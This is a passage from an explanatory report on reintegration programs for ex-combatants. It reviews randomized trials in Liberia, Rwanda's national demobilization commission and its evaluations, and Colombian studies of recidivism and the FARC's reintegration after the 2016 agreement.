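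Farming was the obvious alternative to mining, and before the lottery 87 percent of the men said they were very interested in it. Land was plentiful, but most of it was rainforest that they had to clear by hand. Tools and seeds were expensive by the time they reached a remote village, and almost nobody could get a loan. Meanwhile, the price of gold was rising, and the state had little presence in the mining areas.

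The old chains of command probably explain less. Only 13 percent of the men said they were close to a former commander, and 2 percent said they still reported to one. About 47 percent had done illegal work in the past week, but only 23 percent called it their main source of income. Most grew food for themselves and earned cash wherever they could, on average about $47 a month.

### What the lottery offered

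The study covered 1,123 men in 138 communities. Nearly three-quarters of the men had belonged to an armed faction. The charity offered the program to 640 men chosen by lottery, and the other 483 formed the comparison group. The study excludes 27 former generals whom the charity admitted without a draw because the UN thought it too risky to turn them away. It analyzes women separately.

Men who accepted spent three to four months at a residential center, where they learned to grow rice and vegetables, raise animals, and tend rubber and palm trees. They also took basic literacy lessons and, three times a week, a "life skills" class on anger, wartime memories and settling disputes, led by ex-combatants. Afterwards the charity drove each man to a community of his choice, helped arrange land there and gave him about $125 in tools and supplies. The program cost about $1,275 per person, excluding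 construction of the centers and head office expenses.

Nearly three-quarters of the men offered a place turned up, and most of those who didn't had received only a few days' notice. Fights, protests or strikes broke out at the centers every week, but 94 percent of those who came graduated.

### Fourteen months later

Interviewers found 91 percent of the men 14 months after the training, although many used several names and almost half had moved. Blattman and Annan published the results in *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (2016), and J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials, summarizes the main figures in *The Impact of Employment on High-Risk Men in Liberia*. These figures measure the effect of being offered the program, whether or not the man took it up. The effects are about a third larger for men who attended.

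| Outcome | Men without an offer | Effect of an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Raises crops or animals | 61% | 11.8 points higher |
| Hours a week spent farming | about 12 | about 3 more |
| Hours a week of illegal mining, logging or rubber tapping | almost 16 | 18% fewer |
| Does any such illegal work | 40% | no clear change |
| Contacts with mercenary recruiters and similar steps, out of 12 | about 1 | about 20% fewer |

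The program moved hours from illegal work to farming, but almost nobody gave up illegal work altogether. Blattman and Annan explain this with a model in which a man divides his time so that his last hour of farming earns him as much as his last hour of mining, after allowing for the risk of getting caught. Suppose, using invented figures, that mining pays a constant 30 cents an hour, and that farming pays 60 cents for the first hour of the week and a cent less for each further hour, because he does the most useful jobs first. In a 49-hour week he will farm for about 30 hours and mine for 19. If training and tools raise his farm earnings by 5 cents an hour, he will farm for 35 hours and mine for 14. To make him stop mining, the program would have to raise his farm earnings by almost 20 cents an hour. Even then he might keep going back to the mine in case the harvest failed, since he has no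 insurance.

The contacts with recruiters came from a war that broke out in neighboring Côte d'Ivoire during the study. The country's president refused to accept defeat in the November 2010 election, and both sides were accused of recruiting Liberian ex-fighters for $500 to $1,500 each. Former commanders began calling secret meetings in Liberian villages. As far as the researchers know, nobody in the study went to fight, and the war ended abruptly in April 2011. The survey therefore asked about smaller steps, such as attending a recruitment meeting or planning to move toward the border. Men offered the farm program reported about a fifth fewer of these steps than men who were not, and they were 40 percent less likely to say they would fight for $1,000.

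These numbers are small. Nearly half of the men without an offer had talked to a commander in the past three months, and those conversations may have had nothing to do with the war. But according to Blattman and Annan's draft, the overall reduction does not depend on that question.

The counseling and life skills classes seem to have changed very little. Men offered the program had much the same friends and ties to commanders as men who were not. They also lost their tempers as often, took no greater part in village affairs, and held the same views on violence and democracy, though they did report more support from people close to them. Yet when graduates were asked what part of the program had most changed their lives, 42 percent named the life skills class or the counseling, 44 percent the skills training and only 3 percent the supplies, so an evaluator who relied on those answers might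 have cut the supplies first.

All of these outcomes are self-reported, and men who had received a free course may have wanted to please the interviewers. But that wouldn't easily explain their answers. The classes dwelt on anger and fighting and didn't discuss illegal mining, yet the men reported less mining and just as much fighting.

### The men who never got their pigs

Graduates could choose supplies for growing vegetables or for raising pigs and poultry. Those who chose animals received materials to build a pen, but the charity couldn't obtain the animals. Some months before the survey, it promised these men $100 in cash instead, without giving a date. They made up about a third of the graduates, and they had not yet been paid when they were interviewed.

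The men had chosen their own packages, so this was not a second lottery. But the draft compares them on 19 characteristics, including wealth, patience and war record, and the only clear difference is that men with more farming experience were slightly more likely to choose animals. Blattman and Annan therefore treat the missing animals as close to an accident. The draft gives the difference in weekly hours between each group and the men without an offer:

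| Weekly hours, against men without an offer | Other men with an offer | Men awaiting cash |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal mining, logging or rubber tapping | 2.3 fewer (15%) | 5.0 fewer (32%) |
| Growing crops | 3.5 more | 1.2 fewer |
| All work | 2.5 more | 5.6 fewer |

The men awaiting cash had taken the same course as the other trainees, but they spent no more time growing crops than men who had not taken it. This is the main evidence for the published article's conclusion that training has little effect without capital. It is suggestive, but not a clean test, because the men had planned to raise pigs or chickens and had none, so they could not yet use some of what they had learned. They also expected $100 soon, which gave them a reason to put off starting a farm until it came.

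These men also did the least illegal work, which is more surprising. Blattman and Annan's explanation is that mining camps and the border were far from the villages where the charity would hand out the money. Travel was slow and few people had phones, so anyone who left risked missing his payment. Most of the men believed the money would come, partly because they had seen the charity return twice with supplies for the vegetable growers. The promise gave them a reason to stay until they were paid, whereas a box of tools gives a man no such reason once he has it. The researchers suggest adding continuing incentives to one-time grants, such as paid public work or payments with conditions attached.

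The gap in illegal hours between the two groups could be due to chance, though. The draft also seems to count men who never attended among the "other men" when it calculates the gap, which would make the supplied graduates look less affected than they were. The men awaiting cash appear to have worked less overall, although that difference could also be due to chance. If the promise of cash kept them away from the mines by keeping them at home, it may also have kept them from legal work elsewhere. This would matter for displaced workers, who might have to move to find another job, because a benefit they would lose by moving could keep them from crime but also from finding work.

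### Almost nine years to repay the cost

In the draft, men who attended the program earned $11.82 more in the month before the survey than they would have otherwise, on a base of about $95. That comes to about $142 a year:

$1,275 ÷ $142 a year ≈ 9.0 years

The men's extra earnings would therefore take almost nine years to cover the program's cost, if the gain lasted that long and there were no interest. At 5 percent interest, it would take about 12 years. The earnings estimate is also very uncertain, with a margin of error from a loss of about $10 a month to a gain of about $34.

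Last month's cash is a poor measure of a farmer's income, however, since he may sell his crop only once or twice a year and eat much of it. The men's land, housing and household goods had clearly improved, so the true gain was probably larger than the cash figure suggests. The program also helped the government to take back mines and plantations peacefully and license them to companies, a major source of national income, and it may have kept some men out of the next war. Nobody has reliably estimated the value of these public benefits, and the case for spending $1,275 per man depends heavily on them.

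Supplies made up less than a tenth of the program's cost. In their 2011 report, Blattman and Annan argued for moving money from training to capital, because programs elsewhere that gave poor people cash, goods or credit had yielded returns of 30 to 60 percent a year, compared with about 11 percent in the Liberian program. They called this argument conjecture based on thin evidence. Their trial couldn't settle the question because nobody in it received capital without training.

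The setting also helped, because land was free on request and the trainees were a small part of each village, so a new farmer did not have to find an employer or take anyone else's job. But many of them settled far from any large market, and the 2011 report suggests that this limited their earnings.

### Cash and therapy in Monrovia

Another trial did hand out capital on its own. Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan (2017), in *Reducing Crime and Violence*, recruited 999 men from five neighborhoods of Monrovia. Recruiters looked for them in drug-dealing spots, abandoned buildings and other places known for crime. Most lived partly by theft or drug dealing, and 38 percent had belonged to an armed group, so the results apply more to high-risk young men in general than to ex-combatants.

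The trial used two lotteries. The first determined which men were offered eight weeks of cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice the automatic thoughts behind their behavior and to practice different responses until they become habits. A local nonprofit ran the sessions, and most of the facilitators had once been fighters or criminals themselves. Groups of 20 met three times a week to work on planning ahead and controlling their anger. They also practiced taking part in ordinary society, for example by tidying up their appearance or visiting a bank. A week after the therapy ended, half of the men won $200, about three months' earnings, in a surprise second lottery. The men therefore fell into four groups, which received therapy, cash, both or neither. Therapy and cash together cost about $530 per person.

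The men spent little of the cash on drugs or drink. Most put it into small businesses such as street trading, and a month later they were clearly better off. Within a year the gain had disappeared, much as it did for Burundi's first wave of recipients. Most of the businesses had failed because of theft, illness, bad weather or confiscation by the authorities. These failures don't refute the argument for capital in the farm trial, which gave seeds and tools to men who had land and had just learned how to use them, and who were therefore in a much stronger position than a street trader in a neighborhood full of thieves.

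The therapy was meant to reduce crime and violence, which the researchers measured with one index of drug selling, theft, fighting, carrying weapons, arrests, hostility and abuse of partners. Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues' *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (2023) reports the results of a follow-up with the men about ten years later. The table shows how much each group differed from the men who received neither treatment, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the men's scores varied. Negative numbers mean less crime and violence.

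| Group | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy only | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Cash only | +0.13 | −0.08 |
| Therapy and cash | −0.25 | −0.25 |

After ten years, men who had received neither therapy nor cash reported about 1.8 thefts or robberies each fortnight. Men who had received therapy, with or without cash, reported about one fewer. Almost all of the 30 scholars who made predictions beforehand thought that therapy alone would have no effect after a decade.

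After one year the cash seemed essential, because therapy had a lasting effect only when a grant followed it. The researchers thought the grant gave the men a few more months of practice, in which they could pay for a room and decent clothes without going back to stealing. The ten-year results make the need for cash less certain. *Did adding cash transfers to Cognitive Behavioral Therapy outperform CBT alone?*, a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, takes up the question, but the published figures are not enough to answer it. The gap between therapy alone and therapy with cash is 0.05 standard deviations, well within the range of chance. The result for therapy alone is borderline, and its statistical significance depends on the method used.

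The accounts of the men's finances differ slightly. *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy as a Cost Effective Tool for Sustained Violence Reduction* (2022), a brief from Innovations for Poverty Action, which coordinated the fieldwork, reports no sign of improved economic performance after one or ten years, with or without therapy. The 2023 article by Blattman and colleagues finds weak evidence of a gain among men who received both therapy and cash, but no lasting gain from cash alone.

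These results also rely on the men's own reports. At the one-year stage, Liberian researchers spent several days with each of 240 men to check their answers on theft, drug use, gambling and homelessness. Their findings matched the survey about 80 percent of the time, and men who had received therapy were no more likely to have hidden things. By the ten-year survey, 103 of the 999 men had died. About a quarter of them died violently, mostly killed by mobs who suspected them of stealing. Neither the therapy nor the cash detectably changed the death rate.

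Almost all of the ten-year reduction in crime came from the quarter of men who had been the most violent and criminal at the start. Their scores fell by 0.91 standard deviations with therapy and by 1.25 with therapy and cash, while the other three-quarters hardly changed. The classes in the farm program may have achieved so little because there was much less crime to prevent, although the teaching differed too. Only about 2 percent of the farm trial's comparison group admitted to stealing, and about 2 percent to selling drugs.

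## Rwanda: two decades of support from one national commission

Most of the programs described so far closed after a few years. Rwanda's has run since 1997 under a single national commission, long enough for officials to see who was still struggling and go back to help them. The evidence on its results is mainly monitoring surveys and evaluators' interviews, which are much weaker evidence than the Liberian trials.

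The commission grew out of the 1994 genocide, in which more than a million Tutsi and moderate Hutu died in 100 days. The Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel movement led by Paul Kagame, now the president, took power, and the defeated army and its militias fled to what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. The commission therefore had to shrink the winners' army while persuading their enemies to come home. It has served more than 70,000 people, according to the World Bank's *New Beginnings for Ex-Combatants in Rwanda* (2019). World Bank projects supported it from 2002 to 2008 and from 2009 to 2017, and the government has continued the work since. In October 2025 the commission discharged the 143 members of its 75th intake from the armed groups in Congo, according to the Government of Rwanda's *Over 12,000 ex-combatants reintegrated into Rwandan society since 2001* (2025).

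### From the camp to the village

Many fighters in Congo feared prosecution if they returned, and their commanders controlled them tightly. The commission employs former commanders to phone men they served with and describe life in Rwanda. Those who come back go to a camp at Mutobo, in the north, for medical care and lessons in history, civics, basic business and practical skills. The current course lasts three months, according to allAfrica's *What Next After Defecting From FDLR?* (2026). (The FDLR is the main Rwandan Hutu armed group in Congo.) The fighters' families attend a shorter version. Former child soldiers spend at least a year in a separate center before staff place them with relatives or foster parents.

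Staff also screen everyone at Mutobo for mental illness. They began after a 2012 survey there in which as many as a third of respondents scored high for severe problems. By 2017 the commission had referred more than 3,500 people to specialists. In Burundi, counseling was officially available, but many ex-combatants never received any.

An ex-combatant receives a reinsertion kit on leaving the camp. Under the second project, the kit included a grant of $95 for the journey home, household goods, food and medical insurance, according to the World Bank's *Emergency Demobilization and Reintegration in Rwanda* (2013). A larger reintegration grant follows once he has settled. Under the first project, this grant was due within nine months of discharge, and the World Bank's *Rwanda Demobilization and Reintegration Project* reports that 98 percent of the ex-combatants surveyed were paid on time.

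### A second window for people who fall behind

After these payments, the commission offers more help to people who are still in difficulty through its Vulnerable Support Window. They can spend two years in formal education, take a vocational course or do an apprenticeship. Women and former child soldiers qualify automatically. One man who had spent 23 years in the forests of Congo and had never been to school chose six months of welding training. The first World Bank project also set out to help people discharged before 2002 who remained poor, so some got a second chance years after going home.

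This arrangement avoids having to predict at discharge who will fail, which no large program can do reliably. A modest payment to everyone, followed by a larger one to those who need it, costs less than giving everyone the full package because less money goes to people who would have managed anyway. But the commission has to track people for years, and anyone who knows about the window has some reason to look poor when it opens. The same trade-offs would arise with displaced workers, many of whom would find new work quickly while others would not.

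This extra help is also hard to evaluate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average ex-combatant earns 100 a month and the commission picks out a group averaging 40. Some of them are always poor, but others have just had a bad harvest, so the group's average would rise to 60 the following year without help. With help it rises to 75. The true effect is 15, but a before-and-after comparison gives 35. Comparing the group with other ex-combatants makes the help look like a failure, because the group still earns 25 less than they do.

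The commission has also changed what it offers. Universalia, a consulting firm that evaluated the second project, reports that years of experience led Rwanda to prefer training followed by a placement, often in a cooperative, to giving people the means to start small businesses. This seems to contradict the Liberian farm study, which recommended shifting money from training to capital. The two may be closer than they look, since a cooperative can give a new tailor or builder customers and shared tools, which the carpenters of Sierra Leone often lacked. The Bank commissioned a study, *Making Vocational Training Work* (Finn, Baxter and Onur, 2016), to find out whether the results of Rwanda's vocational courses lasted and to draw out principles for other countries.

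Disabled ex-combatants receive the most intensive support. By 2018 the program had built 832 adapted houses and ten workshops, and the most severely disabled also receive an allowance and free medical care. In 2007 the government extended the commission's disability rating scale to the whole population by law, a rare case of a DDR program improving a service for everyone else.

### Targets, costs and disputed ratings

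The first World Bank project cost $53.3 million and discharged 29,766 people, or about $1,790 each, though it also paid for help to people who had left earlier. It discharged 22,675 government soldiers, more than the 20,000 planned, but only 7,091 members of armed groups, compared with an original goal of 25,000, so it largely became a program for shrinking the victorious army.

Another aim was to move public money from defense to social services. Spending on health and education rose from 29.4 billion Rwandan francs to 75 billion by 2007, far above the target of 45.7 billion. We can't tell from this how much of the increase came from having fewer soldiers, because the economy was also growing and donors paid for much of the budget.

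The Bank's staff rated the project's outcome "substantial" in their 2009 completion report, but its independent reviewers rated it "moderately unsatisfactory" a few months later and thought the results were less likely to last. One reason for the doubts, according to the World Bank's *Rwanda Country Program Evaluation, FY09–17* (2018), was that the project's indicators were too weak to establish that it had helped people reintegrate.

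The second project was smaller. It began with about $8 million from the Bank and $9 million from trust funds. The World Bank's *Second Demobilization and Reintegration Project* records a further $9 million in 2014, and the World Bank's *Additional Financing Rwanda SEDRP* another $0.8 million in 2017, which brings the total to roughly $27 million. The indicators were better this time:

| Measure | October 2012 | Final result | Target |
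|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers discharged | 3,910 | 4,000 | 4,000 at most |
| Armed-group members discharged, including children | 2,938 | 4,849 | 5,500 at most |
| Economically active | 67% | over 77% | 70% |
| Say their community accepts them | 53% | almost two-thirds | 80% |

The project exceeded its target for work but missed its target for acceptance by about 15 points. The final figure for work covers only people who had received a reintegration grant, so part of the rise may reflect who was counted. Agriculture provides three-quarters of employment in Rwanda, so "economically active" can mean little more than having land to farm.

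The World Bank's completion report, *Rwanda* (2018), rated the outcome satisfactory. It concluded that programs should combine economic, social and medical help, and that cooperatives improve both incomes and relations with neighbors. Both conclusions are plausible, but people who join cooperatives are probably more sociable or better connected to begin with, which could explain much of the improvement attributed to cooperatives.

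### What the German evaluation found

Between 2004 and 2009 Germany spent about €8.8 million on training, public works and medical treatment in eight Rwandan districts. Two years after the program ended, Kundermann and Dukundane interviewed ex-combatants for *Support to the Reintegration of Ex-Combatants, Rwanda* (2011) and traced changes in their circumstances. They judged that circumstances were improving for 61 percent, going up and down for 28 percent, and getting worse for 11 percent.

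Most of the people the program had supported earned more than a comparison group, by 129 percent on average. People who had been on the public works, who were more vulnerable, earned 51 percent more. Most of those who had learned a trade kept farming and added a second, often small, income from masonry or electrical work. However, the comparison group had better food security, which suggests the groups may have differed from the start, since people with more land eat better and have less need to learn a trade. If so, training does not explain all of the income gap.

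The public works did more for local relations than for lasting incomes. Ex-combatants and civilians built roads and terraced hillsides together, which avoided some of the resentment that arises when only former fighters get help. Residents thought theft was less likely while ex-combatants had jobs. About 70 percent of the workers invested part of their pay, for example in livestock or land, but because the jobs were temporary, they did not lift the poorest workers out of their general vulnerability.

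Kundermann and Dukundane rated the program good overall but criticized it for neglecting women. Planners of the national program expected women to make up 0.1 percent of about 70,000 ex-combatants, or some 70 people. Medical spending also seems to have been lopsided, with a large part of the budget going to the 2.5 percent of patients who were severely disabled.

### Parity with the neighbors

To judge whether ex-combatants were well off enough for a program to stop, the German evaluators often compared them with the people around them, a standard usually called parity. They noted that ex-combatants saw their situation as much like that of the rest of the community, and 55 percent felt at least as well integrated as other citizens.

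Parity with neighbors is a useful standard in a poor district, where it would be unrealistic to expect every former soldier to escape poverty and unfair to keep paying him after he had overtaken them. It also adjusts for the state of the economy, since a good harvest or a building boom helps former soldiers and their neighbors alike. Measuring it doesn't require withholding support from a comparison group, which is often politically impossible.

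But it can't measure what a program did, because it sets ex-combatants against their neighbors and not against similar ex-combatants who had no help:

parity gap = neighbors' outcome − ex-combatants' outcome

Suppose 70 percent of each group has a stable living. The parity gap is then zero, whether the program helped, did nothing or did harm. If 60 percent of the ex-combatants would have managed without the program, it added ten percentage points. If 70 percent would have managed, it added nothing. If they were capable men with savings and 75 percent would have managed, the months they spent waiting for a grant may have held them back.

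The choice of neighbors also matters. Most ex-combatants are men of working age, so a fair comparison would be with other men of that age. Compared with a whole village, including the old and the sick, they could reach parity while still doing worse than those men. Crowding out also makes ex-combatants look better off in any comparison with people living nearby. After mass job loss, displaced workers could reach parity because most of their neighbors had lost their jobs too.

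Reported acceptance is also hard to interpret. It was almost two-thirds in the Bank's second project but 100 percent among the ex-combatants in the German evaluation. The United Nations' *Support to the Reintegration of Ex-FDLR Combatants and Dependents Repatriated to Rwanda* (2022) reports 95 percent, against a target of 90. The UN project spent just under $1.5 million over 18 months on 554 ex-combatants, 249 women and 832 children who had come back from Congo in November 2018, and it started 13 months after their return. Its evaluators relied mostly on 25 focus groups and 28 interviews, and people may find it awkward to say in front of others that their village shuns them.

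The evaluators heard of nobody in the group returning to the fighting, which is firmer evidence and a good sign. They also noted that the project had reported what it delivered but not what changed as a result, and recommended that future projects last at least three years.

### The same donors in seven countries

Until 2009 Rwanda's program belonged to the Multi-country Demobilization and Reintegration Program, or MDRP, which the World Bank and about a dozen donors set up in 2002 for the region around Congo. It spent more than $450 million on about 300,000 people, around $1,500 each. Disch, Bezerra and colleagues (2010), in *Multi-country Demobilization and Reintegration Program*, evaluated it at the end, and give these figures for the end of 2008:

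| Country | Target | Discharged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 15,310 | 16,256 | 106% |
| Central African Republic | 7,565 | 7,556 | 100% |
| Angola | 105,000 | 97,390 | 93% |
| Rwanda | 36,000 | 29,764 | 83% |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | 150,000 | 102,014 | 68% |
| Burundi | 55,000 | 26,283 | 48% |
| Republic of Congo | 11,000 | 0 | 0% |

The percentages are a poor way to rank the programs, because many targets were guesses, and Burundi's was known to be too high from the start. Discharge is also only the first step. The Central African Republic discharged practically everyone on its list, but when evaluators visited 35 of the 41 community projects that officials had declared complete, only 17 were finished.

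Donors and rules were broadly the same across the region, so much of the variation must come from the countries themselves. Disch and colleagues blame delays mainly on political stalemate and weak management, and see ownership by national authorities as the key to success. They found that a stable government could work with donors much more easily than a transitional one whose survival depended on the soldiers it was supposed to discharge. They did no fieldwork on results in each country, but their explanation fits Rwanda, where one party controlled the army, the ministries and the commission.

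The regional program was less successful at bringing fighters home across borders, which only a regional program could do. The commission had received 10,029 members of armed groups by October 2012 and 12,602 by October 2025, an average of only about 200 a year between those dates. With so few arriving, much of the German program's help went to people demobilized years earlier, who posed no immediate danger. Kundermann and Dukundane thought this limited the program's effect on regional peace.

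### Credit for the state, and the price of control

Rwanda's economy grew by an average of 7.4 percent a year between 2008 and 2017, and the poverty rate fell from 57 percent in 2006 to 39 percent in 2014. Public investment, much of it funded by aid, drove the growth and probably created plenty of work for newly trained masons. From 2008 the government also built up a general welfare program that gave cash to poor people unable to work and paid public works jobs to those who could. Ex-combatants' poor neighbors could therefore get help too, which may have eased resentment.

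This makes it hard to give the commission much of the credit for ex-combatants' incomes. Kundermann and Dukundane say that good economic conditions largely supported the results, and that the German program was not decisive in creating those conditions. But growth alone doesn't get 3,500 people screened for treatment or grants paid on time. Rwanda's administration does this kind of work well, partly because local officials sign performance contracts and have to answer for the results.

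The World Bank's independent evaluators warn that Rwanda's strong government leadership and discipline may limit how far its lessons apply elsewhere. They also note that the country scores low on international measures of media freedom and of citizens' ability to hold their government to account. Companies close to the government, the ruling party and the military dominate the private sector. In 2012 donors cut aid because they suspected Rwanda of backing rebels in eastern Congo, the region from which the commission was trying to bring fighters home.

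Political control also affects how reliable the surveys are. The course at Mutobo teaches history and civics as well as trades, and the allAfrica article, which is sympathetic to the program, describes it as a way to undo years of "ideological captivity". A skeptic could see the same lessons as a test of loyalty. A man who has just spent three months studying the official account of his country's past has good reason to tell an interviewer that all is well, whatever he thinks. The favorable answers may still be true, but they are less informative than they would be in a country with a freer press.

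The German evaluators saw no sign of former fighters rearming, but they found a high level of mistrust between citizens. Half of the ex-combatants still saw themselves, or were seen by others, as at least partly military. The evaluators could not tell whether reintegration would hold if conflict threatened again.

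## Colombia: schooling, family ties and the return to crime

In Liberia and Rwanda, researchers relied mostly on what ex-combatants said about themselves. In Colombia, they could also match survey answers with police records, which show later arrests whether or not ex-combatants reported them. Colombia has also tried two different models of reintegration, one built around individuals and the other around groups, both while other armed groups were still fighting.

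### Two models

The individual model served two groups of ex-combatants. Paramilitaries, who belonged to private militias that fought left-wing guerrillas, demobilized in whole units after their leaders negotiated with the government in the early 2000s. Guerrillas, mostly from the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), deserted one at a time. About 60,000 ex-combatants had registered with the national reintegration agency by 2016.

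Each person worked with a caseworker on a personal plan over several years. The agency offered schooling, counseling, health care and help finding work, and paid a monthly allowance to people who kept attending. Blattman and Annan suggested something similar after their farm trial in Liberia.

The collective model followed the 2016 peace agreement with the FARC. According to Global Issues' *UN Envoy hails Colombia's peace process as global model* (2025), more than 13,000 members laid down their arms within a year. Many wanted to stay together, so the government set up rural settlements where they could live with their families and former comrades, and funded cooperatives and other income projects. Former members also received a monthly allowance and could draw up individual plans.

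The individual model is based on the assumption that ex-combatants do better once they depend less on the people they fought beside. The collective model uses those ties, because people who have trusted each other for years may run a farm together better than strangers would. Much of the Colombian evidence bears on which assumption is right, but nobody has compared the two models on similar people.

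### Who went back to crime

*Explaining Recidivism of Ex-combatants in Colombia* (Kaplan and Nussio, 2018) combines a representative survey of ex-combatants with police records. According to a summary on the sociology website The Society Pages (2016), interviewers surveyed 1,485 men and women in 2008, and the police records ran to June 2012. The researchers estimated how each characteristic affected the time until a person's arrest, and they used 98 longer interviews to explore people's motives.

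About 20 percent of Colombia's ex-combatants had returned to illegal activity. The Cambridge doctoral thesis *Recidivism among ex-combatants of illegal armed groups in Colombia* (2020) gives a much lower figure of 7.3 percent, for 16,834 people who registered with the program in 2006. But it covers only two years for each person. If people kept reoffending at the same pace, the share after six years would be

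1 − 0.927³ ≈ 20%

so the two figures are compatible. Both probably understate the true amount of crime, since the police don't catch everyone.

The main associations in Kaplan and Nussio's study were as follows:

| Characteristic | Return to crime |
|---|---|
| Earned a high-school diploma | 44% less likely |
| Has strong family ties | Less likely |
| Has children | Less likely |
| Lives near criminal groups | More likely |
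| Has antisocial personality traits | More likely |
| Joined the armed group for personal motives | More likely, above all for paramilitaries |
| Faces threats or worsening economic prospects | Little difference |

The thesis tested a different set of characteristics: gender, age at registration, ethnicity, former group and manner of demobilization. Together they helped predict who reoffended. An agency can offer classes or help someone find his family, but it can't change these characteristics. It could use them to decide whom to watch more closely.

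Kaplan and Nussio's finding about economic prospects is the most surprising, because most reintegration programs assume that poverty pushes people back into crime. Colombia Reports' *Education key to keep Colombia's ex-combatants on the straight and narrow* (2016) adds that unemployment made no major difference to reoffending among former FARC members, and that former paramilitaries without work were, if anything, slightly less likely to reoffend. The result for paramilitaries may partly reflect what people called work, since a man paid by a drug gang is unlikely to describe himself as unemployed.

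Income may still matter. Many of the ex-combatants were receiving an allowance, so the study mostly compares poor people who had some support with each other. It can't show what would have happened if the payments had stopped for everybody.

*Peer Effects and Recidivism* uses the criminal records of more than 16,000 former paramilitaries from 2013 to 2016 and looks at illegal gold production, which has become very profitable in parts of Colombia. Ex-combatants did commit more crime when illegal work paid better, and also when the people they had served with committed more. A man who is no poorer than before can return to crime because a friend from his old unit offers him a share in a mine.

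The same research suggests a risk in the collective model, because a settlement full of former comrades could spread crime as easily as farming skills. This won't necessarily happen, since the paramilitaries had often kept their links to commanders in the drug trade, while FARC settlements have a legal project for people to join. But if one respected member leaves for an armed group, the others are probably more at risk of following than if they lived among strangers.

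### Does a diploma keep people out of trouble?

About 90 percent of ex-combatants left their groups without a high-school education, and about a fifth of Kaplan and Nussio's sample later finished high school. If 20 percent overall returned to crime, and graduates were 44 percent less likely to than non-graduates, then roughly 12 percent of graduates and 22 percent of non-graduates did.

The schooling itself need not have caused any of this gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of ex-combatants are steady people, 10 percent of whom will reoffend whether or not they go to school, and that the other half are restless people, 30 percent of whom will. Suppose also that 90 percent of the graduates are steady, compared with 40 percent of everyone else:

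graduates: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%

others: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%

These are the same rates as before, although in this example the classes prevented no crimes and the people who finished them were steadier to begin with.

But selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole result. In the example, steady people are nine times as likely to graduate as restless ones, 36 percent against 4 percent. Kaplan and Nussio also had measures of antisocial personality and family ties, which should capture part of the difference between steady and restless people. So schooling probably has some real effect, but it could easily be half of what the 44 percent suggests, or less.

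Finishing high school takes years, and a man arrested in his second year won't graduate. Unless an analysis counts people as graduates only from the day they get the diploma, it will overstate how much finishing school reduces arrests.

If schooling helps, it probably doesn't do so mainly by getting people jobs, because having a job made so little difference to reoffending. It may help by filling the week, or by introducing ex-combatants to people who never fought. Attendance also brought the allowance and regular contact with a caseworker, so a diploma may partly reflect how much of the whole program someone received. If so, a good apprenticeship might work as well. Colombia didn't assign school places by lottery, which would have gone a long way toward settling the question.

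In the interviews, 28 percent of ex-combatants valued schooling above every other part of the program. One explained that the program wouldn't last forever, but "if I finish my studies, I'll always have that." These ratings suggest that people will attend classes, but they are weak evidence that schooling reduces crime, since the Liberian farm trainees praised life skills classes that changed very little.

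In Sierra Leone, by contrast, more educated fighters had more difficulty with work and politics, but most of them were educated before the program rather than through it.

### What happened to the towns

An ex-combatant's return can also affect people who never fought. *The Reintegration of Ex-Combatants and Post-Conflict Violence* (González Peña and Dorussen, 2019) compared crime across Colombian municipalities from 2003 to 2013. It distinguished former paramilitaries from former guerrillas, and people still in the program from those who had dropped out. Having more ex-combatants in a municipality did not systematically raise its homicide rate, though it may have raised robberies.

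Places with more former paramilitaries outside the reintegration program had more homicides and robberies. Places with more former guerrillas had more robberies, whether or not the guerrillas were in the program, but those with more guerrillas in the program had fewer homicides. González Peña and Dorussen had expected the two groups to differ. Guerrillas tended to come home poorer, which makes theft more tempting, while paramilitaries had demobilized together and kept closer ties, which makes organized violence easier.

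These comparisons are hard to interpret because ex-combatants often settled in places that already had more crime, which can make them appear to have caused it. González Peña and Dorussen therefore used ex-combatants' birthplaces to predict where they settled, and looked only at that predicted settlement, because later crime can't change where someone was born. With this correction, ex-combatants outside the program raised crime, while those in the program tended to lower it.

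The method assumes that birthplace affects crime only through where ex-combatants live. That is doubtful, because a town may have stayed violent for the same reasons it produced many fighters, such as a smuggling route. Birthplace also does little to explain who stays in a program. Men already earning money from crime have less use for an allowance and a class, so offending may cause them to drop out rather than result from it. It is also odd that adding former fighters to a town would reduce crime. Caseworkers and money arriving with them could explain it, but so could some other difference between towns that the analysis missed.

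The receiving community may matter as well. *Community counts* (Kaplan and Nussio 2018) uses survey data to compare ex-combatants in different communities. Those in communities where residents took more part in local life found it easier to reintegrate socially and felt less need to organize among themselves. This gives the individual model some support, since ex-combatants seem to rely on old comrades partly because others won't accept them. But it also suggests that a program should fund the community's own associations as well as the newcomer.

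Sociable people may have picked livelier communities or judged them more kindly, so the survey can't establish which came first. A smaller study, *Social reintegration of ex-combatants in two peace communities in Colombia*, gives a better idea of how communities could help. It relies mainly on interviews in two places where residents had organized to keep the war out. Both communities gave ex-combatants some guarantee of safety, reduced the stigma against them and let them take part in local affairs. The better-established community, a peasant association on the Carare River, had better results, but few towns have as much experience negotiating with armed groups.

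### The FARC, ten years on

A UN mission monitors Colombia's peace agreement. The table combines the June 2026 UN report (United Nations, 2026) with figures the mission's head, Miroslav Jenča, gave the Security Council in October, as reported in Global Issues' *Colombia peace deal must endure as insecurity grows, Security Council hears* (2026).

| Measure | 2026 figure |
|---|---|
| Former FARC members still in reintegration | more than 11,000 |
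| Income projects | about 6,000 |
| Cooperatives | about 300 |
| People in formal jobs | about 2,400 |
| Land delivered for reintegration | 20,628 hectares |
| Homes handed over in the settlements | 556 |
| Ex-combatants killed since the agreement | 501 |

There are about 6,000 projects for 11,000 people, so the average project has at most about two members unless many people belong to several. Nearly 85 percent of the ex-combatants now live outside the settlements. The collective model has therefore become largely individual in practice, with many small family businesses and fewer real cooperatives. People outside the settlements don't qualify for the new homes there and need other help, such as credit or support to build their own.

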